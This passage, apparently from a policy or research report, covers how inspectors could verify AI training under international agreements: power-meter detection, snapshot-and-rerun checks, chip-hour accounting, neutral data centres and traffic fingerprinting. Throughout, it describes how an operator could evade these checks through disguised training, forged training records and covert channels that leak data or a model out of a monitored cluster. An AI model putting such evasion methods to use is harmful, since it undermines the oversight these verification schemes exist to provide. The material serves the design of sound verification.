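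Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day, so the researchers combined the evidence from many periods. They calculate p, the share of normal periods that look at least as much like training as the one in question, and turn it into a factor of 1/(2√p). If p is 0.01, the factor is 5. If p is 0.5, the factor is about 0.7. The program multiplies the factors as the day goes on and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. Five periods in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125, while a run of ordinary periods pushes the product back down. In theory, a compliant building has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting off an alarm, as long as its false alarms are independent. In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 compliant days set off an alarm.

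This method also worked fairly well against disguised training. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still detected 87% of those runs within a day. Some of the remaining runs would have gone undetected however long the program monitored them.

These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements. The researchers had to construct the simulated inference and have not compared it with real power readings, so the false-alarm rates are the least certain part. A meter also detects a rhythm in power use without showing its cause. Servers that only read prompts, or that evaluate a model on thousands of test questions, may produce a similar rhythm. Permitted fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would too. The program also cannot identify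 which customer's job it has found.

### How much hidden work a meter can rule out

Some proposed agreements limit the amount of computation in a training run, and inspectors might be able to use a power meter to check how much work the chips did. All computation takes energy, so an inspector could add up the energy that the declared work should have used and check whether the meter shows more. This is similar to nuclear material accountancy, which compares declared amounts of nuclear material with measured ones.

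The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. It depends on the precision of the numbers, on the data, and on the chip's voltage, and the meter records none of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work could fit inside that uncertainty. They express it as a fraction, β, of the declared-type operations that the chip could perform if it ran flat out for the whole period. The bound is the smaller of two limits:

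β = min { [h(r₁ − r₀) + ΔP/F] / c , γ(1 − h) }

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work may use from r₀ to r₁ joules per operation, and c is the least energy, in joules, that a hidden operation could use. ΔP is the uncertainty in the chip's background power, F is its peak speed, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work could run than the declared work.

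The left-hand limit comes from energy. More declared work makes the expected energy use more uncertain, which leaves more room to hide undeclared work. The right-hand limit comes from time, because a chip that is busy with declared work has less time for anything else. The worst case for an inspector is therefore a partly used chip.

The researchers measured these quantities on Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. The declared work cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the cheapest hidden operation about 0.51. Background power was uncertain by 41.2 watts, the peak speed was 312 trillion operations a second, and γ was 2, because the chip can do lower-precision arithmetic twice as fast. The worst case is at h = 0.42:

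energy limit: (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

time limit: 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16

An operator could truthfully declare that a chip was using 42% of its capacity, and the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to another 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use faster, lower-precision arithmetic. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. The true worst case for the A100 therefore lies between 41%, which is already a large amount of hidden work, and 116%.

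Inspectors can reduce β by learning more about the declared work. If they rerun it on their own hardware to measure its energy use, and also know the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran, β falls to about 0.34. Without the clock speed, β stays near 1, and no inspector today has an independent way to read it. With further assumptions about the chip's background power and the kind of AI work someone would want to hide, β drops to 0.059.

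Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole data centre. If 0.059 applied to each of 10,000 chips, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to the full output of 590 of them. Inspectors face the same problem with plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

### Training that is mostly inference

All these methods depend on training and inference being separate activities. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, is making the two harder to separate. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. Developers do it with the same software that serves customers, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

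Writing attempts also takes up most of the work. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it uses up to 70% of the computing resources when answers are long. In the systems that *History Rhymes* (2025) examined, it took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, and more than 95% when the developers allowed longer answers. For the largest reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language-model project, the developers used 20 servers to write attempts and 8 to update the model, and those 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting for data.

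An inspector who monitored the 20 servers would see text generation and would probably conclude that they were doing inference. Each chip would be, but as part of a training run. A signature check might also accept the work if the operator had declared text generation for customers. The pattern may differ, though, because attempts at a problem come in large batches, unlike customers' requests. Network records could help by showing that the 20 servers receive new parameters after each update.

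Nobody has tested the detectors on this kind of training. The ordinary training in all of these studies is the older kind, in which every chip runs forward and backward passes over a fixed set of data. Governments that want to limit training would also have to decide which servers to count. Counting only the 8 that change the parameters would miss most of the computation that went into the model, but to count all 28, they would need a way to distinguish the other 20 from servers that answer the public.

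### Whose model it is

No study here identifies who benefits from a training run or whether the model is military, and the American rules depend on both points. The remote-access rule applies to inference as well as training, so detecting training would not show whether a data centre needs a licence. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, an earlier BIS policy statement, from May 2025, does warn about training AI models "for or on behalf of" companies based in China and other embargoed countries, because the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

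Two customers could fine-tune the same open-weight model on the same type of chip, one on questions to a shop's help desk and the other on intercepted messages. If the texts were of similar length, the power readings would be nearly identical. Better sensors are unlikely to change this, since the probes measure the chip's operation, not the meaning of the text. Rahman and Tajdari present this as an advantage, because cloud companies and their customers would be more willing to accept a monitor that cannot read their data.

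A detector's readings can still contradict a declaration. If a customer in Malaysia has declared that it only runs a finished chatbot, but the meter shows six hours of training every night, officials can ask about that specific discrepancy. The customer might answer that it was updating its shop's product recommendation software. This is a common reason to train a model, and the power readings would be consistent with it too.

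## Declared training records checked by recomputation

The customer in Malaysia who says the nightly training is for recommendation software could support that claim by handing over the code and data and letting someone else repeat part of the run. Training is mostly fixed arithmetic, so the same starting parameters, data and settings produce almost the same model every time. An outsider with similar chips can therefore check a claimed result by repeating the computation.

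*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) developed this idea into the scheme that later proposals build on. A harmful training run and a harmless one may differ only in their code and data, so inspectors need to check both, but these are what developers most want to keep secret.

### Snapshots, records and reruns

Shavit's scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the chip and copies the model parameters in its memory to the operator's storage. Large models are spread over many chips, so each copy is only a slice of the model.
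2. The firmware computes a hash of the slice, the same kind of digital fingerprint that a laboratory could use to protect its records. It keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The operator keeps a record of each training run: the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. The verifier gets only hashes of these.
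4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For every hash, the operator has to produce a training record that leads to that slice.
6. The verifier reruns a few segments of the record, starting from one checkpoint and seeing whether the recorded data leads to the next.

Snapshots have to be taken at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. A slice makes a good fingerprint because it contains millions or billions of numbers. Even if each number were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible slices, so nobody could match one by luck.

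The rerun does not have to match exactly. Chips introduce tiny rounding differences that grow as training goes on, so the verifier accepts a segment if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

where W is the checkpoint in the operator's record, W′ is the verifier's own result and ε is a small tolerance. Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training. If the record has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns ten, it repeats only 1% of the work.

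The verifier has to trust the firmware. Shavit wants chips to run only firmware the manufacturer has signed, and manufacturers to sign only versions that include logging. This safeguard fails if the manufacturer is secretly helping the operator, which is a real possibility when both are in the same country.

### Forged records

A successful rerun shows that the recorded training process leads to the model, but not that the operator actually used that process. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, treats these as separate requirements, and the second is much harder to meet.

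An operator could attempt a crude forgery by falsely claiming that a snapshot contains only the random numbers with which training begins, or by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposes to prevent both by requiring operators to generate the starting numbers from a short seed with a known program, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

Other forgeries would pass a rerun. The operator could write "training" code that simply copies finished parameters hidden in the data, and the verifier would reproduce the result exactly. Operators could also join pieces of different runs, leaving faults only at the joins, which a random sample of segments would probably miss. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as requiring the code to have the standard structure of training, shuffling the data in a verifiably random order, and testing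 whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on last. Tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment could find the joins.

Shavit also suggests making operators submit a hash of their data and settings before training starts. This would stop them from tailoring a false record to a snapshot, because no snapshot would exist yet. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training data, so the operator has no complete data set to submit in advance. Random shuffling fails for the same reason, so two of the better defences are hard to apply to reasoning models.

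The evidence so far gives little confidence that recomputation would catch a forged record. Shavit adapted the reruns from a 2021 method for proving who had trained a model, which other researchers soon found ways to fool. A government hiding a training run would be a stronger opponent than those researchers, because it would have the true record to work from and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit left a secure method as an open problem, and two years later Baker and colleagues still described the defences as heuristic and the experiments as limited. The verifier does have one advantage, because operators must commit to a record before they know how it will be tested. The verifier could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods.

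### How many chips to inspect

If a share q of the chips did undeclared work, and each inspection of such a chip would reveal it, the chance that n random inspections find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, as in the example of the laboratory that samples H200s. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 inspections are enough for 10,000 chips or for a million. The calculation assumes that each log would reveal the work, and this is its weak point. If only half of the chips involved had saved a snapshot, the chance of success with 300 inspections would fall to 78%.

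Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. After 30 days, about 95% of the chips in a run would have saved at least one. At that rate, inspectors would need to examine about 40 chips in a data centre of 10,000 to detect the 39-day run of 10²⁴ operations on 757 H100s described earlier.

Searching all the world's chips takes more work. Shavit imagines a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations on some of them. To have a 90% chance of finding the run within 30 days of it finishing, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, or about four per working day, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

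Smaller training runs increase the number of inspections needed. For a run the size of GPT-3's, hidden among ten million H100s, Shavit puts the number at 2.4 million a year, equal to nearly a quarter of the chips. Operators would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip would then face more rounds of inspection.

When the rule limits the size of training runs, a snapshot from before a run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit. Verifiers could compensate by setting their own threshold at half the legal limit.

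### Accounting for chip time

Reruns test only what the operator has declared. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, and point out that a violator will go for whichever the verifier does worst:

| The verifier has to show that | A violation it should catch | Main technical check |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is what ran | A military model declared as a shop's recommender | Rerun part of it |
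| Declared work follows the rules | Honestly declared training on banned data | Test the model, data and code |
| Declared chips did nothing else | An extra training run at night | Account for all chip time |
| There are no other large groups of chips | A hidden data centre | Follow chips from the factory |

The third check is a form of material accountancy, with chip-hours instead of kilograms. One version uses

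chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the work achieved. Suppose that a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and reruns support the claim. At 40% utilisation, the run explains

10²⁵ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 7.0 million chip-hours

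and leaves 0.2 million, less than 3% of the total.

But if the operator's engineers had secretly reached 50% utilization, the declared run would have taken only 5.6 million chip-hours. The records would still leave 0.2 million chip-hours unexplained, and the operator could use the 1.4 million it saved for an undeclared run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The verifier could prevent this by assuming 50% for everyone, but an honest operator that managed only 40% would then have to explain 1.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. Power sensors could also narrow the range, though the tests in the previous section left a wide margin.

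Operators could also declare computation they had not done. An operator could run a job once, save the result, and claim to have run it three times, which would free the time of two runs for other work. To catch this, the verifier would have to look for near-duplicates in the declarations.

Data centres also run jobs unrelated to AI, such as climate models. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell these jobs from training and would exempt some chips from logging until there is one. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator let the verifier monitor. Baker and colleagues would rerun segments of simulations as well as training runs. They add that an AI company claiming to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious even without this check.

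### A data centre that neither side controls

A developer will not give a rival government its model so that the government can check a training run. Shavit proposes running the check on a small group of chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The operator loads the real data, and the machines check it against the hashes submitted earlier, do the rerun, and output only "passed" or "failed".

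*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, develops this idea into a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The verifier can run secret tests there on a model it never sees, without showing the tests to the operator. Baker and colleagues describe a way to divide control of such a site. The verifier supplies and secures the machines so that it can trust the result, while the operator guards the outer room and checks everyone and everything that leaves.

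Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rely on similar reruns. The operator would keep a register of what its chips did, the verifier would repeat part of the work, and the operator would have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. But they call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". The neutral site would probably need the same types of chip as the operator's own data centre, and if those chips come from the operator's country, the verifier has to worry that they contain hidden functions. Harack and colleagues also expect the site's location to affect how governments judge the risk that one of them will leave the agreement.

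Some AI chips can already do part of this job through "confidential computing". The chip runs a program that both sides have approved on data that neither can read, and signs the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this technology with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. A chip could similarly sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. To stop an operator from deleting inconvenient certificates, the chip could keep a count of them that nobody can reduce.

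As with location checks, the operator has the chip and can attack it. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Some such flaws are in the silicon, where no update can fix them. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors also can't confirm that a finished advanced chip matches its published design without destroying it, so they would have to take some apart and assume the rest were the same.

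### Fingerprinting the traffic

An alternative is to monitor the data going in and out of the chips, without trusting the chips themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data link between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The device would hash everything that passes and send the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would store the original data. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared work accounts for it.

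Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive glass splitter on the line to the verifier gives the operator a copy of the light signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device overwrites the technical labels on each data packet with random numbers so that the operator can't hide messages in them. Both sides supply these numbers, and each commits to its own before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the outcome. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could otherwise carry a hidden message.

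If 0.1% of the operator's records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3%. Random challenges are therefore likely to expose large-scale misreporting but would probably miss a single hidden message.

The device is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the building, not to stop the work itself. Some data could still leak, because a language model's output is partly random and small hardware differences make it impossible to check every word exactly. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator controlling all the output of 200,000 chips could exploit this to send out about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The Chinese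 company DeepSeek released such software in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

A much slower leak would remain. The operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in when each answer breaks off. At a normal failure rate, this comes to about 1,200 bits a day, enough to send one new protein design roughly every day. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, so specifying a chain of 300 takes 300 × log₂20, or about 1,300 bits. Cankaya and colleagues note that nearly all useful results are far larger, which is certainly true of models.

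Scher and Thiergart propose a cruder limit on the cables. Inspectors could confirm that each group of chips (128, for example) has fast internal connections but only a very slow one to the outside. That connection would be fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would not need access to the operator's code, and existing equipment would probably need only minor changes.

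### Progress and cost

None of these proposals exists as a complete system, and the estimates cover different parts of the work:

| Proposal | Operator declares | Verifier measures | Built or tested | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chips owned, hashes of training records | Snapshots on sampled chips, reruns | An earlier rerun method, which others fooled | About 232 inspectors worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations |
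| Scher and Thiergart | Register of chip activity | Reruns, chip counts, connection speeds | Most methods need years of research | Inspections could start at once; add-on security processors in under two years |
| Baker and colleagues | Chips, models, data and code | Chip certificates, network traffic, power, staff accounts | Confidential computing pilots, small forgery experiments | No total; possibly millions of sensors |
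| Harack and colleagues | Hashes of all computing work | Secret tests in a neutral data centre | Confidential computing is on sale; the neutral site is a plan | Devices outside the chip perhaps in months, new chip features in several years |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Data behind each hash | Hashes of all traffic | A slow software simulation, no hardware | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration |

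The last estimate is for a first device, which would still have to withstand attacks by experts. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing network equipment that works at such speeds.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites, which makes the forecast more credible, but it depends on governments making that effort. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for research on one family of add-on devices, about the price of 18 of the servers in the Georgia smuggling case.

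### Chips that are not on the list

Random sampling works only if the verifier has a complete list of chips to sample from. Shavit proposes starting the list at the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitably advanced chips in 2023. Monitors would track each batch through cutting, packaging and sale, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. A public or shared directory would then record every change of owner.

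Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator may not need a large building. Baker and colleagues would still use satellite images, records from suppliers of cooling and power equipment, and inspections of suspicious places, but they warn that a data centre could be underground or underwater.

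Chips sold before the system starts are a more immediate problem. Many lack the necessary security features, and governments do not know where all of them are. The median estimate discussed earlier was that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If all of these were H100s working together at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Shavit acknowledges that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the runs that the scheme can reliably detect. These chips will matter less as they age, though better algorithms will let developers do more with them.

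Baker and colleagues expect people to help here. Three of their six layers of verification are technical: security features in the chip, devices that read network traffic, and sensors that measure power and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would involve many people who might talk. Companies could be required to send staff regularly to an office that the verifier secures, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant.

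The personnel layers need little new technology, and the defectors Hussein Kamel and Vladimir Pasechnik show how much one insider can reveal. But both were senior officials who left years after the deception began. Intelligence has a mixed record, since none of the sites that UNSCOM inspected on tips from governments belonged to Iraq's biological programme. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken as AI takes over more of AI development, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

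The six layers are also not fully independent. One way to deal with hidden chips is to build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a licence. To introduce them, governments would first have to find all the factories and perhaps the older data centres, probably through inspections, satellite images and informants. If that search failed, several layers would be weakened at once.

### A verified model with two uses

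Suppose all of this works, and a company declares that it trained a model to predict how toxic a protein is to human cells. Inspectors find snapshots of the model on the company's chips. The company produces its training record, and the reruns match it. The chip-hours are all accounted for, and nobody finds any unlisted chips. The verifier can conclude that the declaration is correct and complete.

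A drug company would use this model to discard harmful candidates before testing them. Someone looking for a poison could give it the same candidates and keep the harmful ones. Both would use the same parameters, trained on the same data with the same code. The only difference would be which candidates they kept, and they could sort the list on a laptop.

The verifier could still enforce a rule about the model itself. If an agreement banned training on the sequences of certain toxins, a program in the neutral data centre could search the training data and report only the result. The operator might try to disguise the sequences, but there is at least a definite answer to whether the data contains them. However, a model probably needs examples of toxins to recognise them, so the ban would also hurt the drug company. A limit on test scores would have the same effect, because a model that predicts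 toxicity well is useful for both purposes. If governments exempted legitimate drug research, they would again have to ask who the developer is and what it intends. Baker and colleagues propose methods for checking technical rules, and say that deciding which rules would achieve a policy's aims needs separate analysis.

The model might also be too small for the system to detect. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but eight H100s could complete a training run of 10²² operations in 37 days. Inspectors using Shavit's snapshots would have to examine about a third of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre every month to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight.

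Because finished models are easy to copy, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping important ones inside closely monitored data centres, so that every use happens where the verifier can check it. Inspectors could then read each customer's list of proteins and the scores returned, but these might not reveal the customer's purpose, since a drug company and a poisoner could submit the same list.
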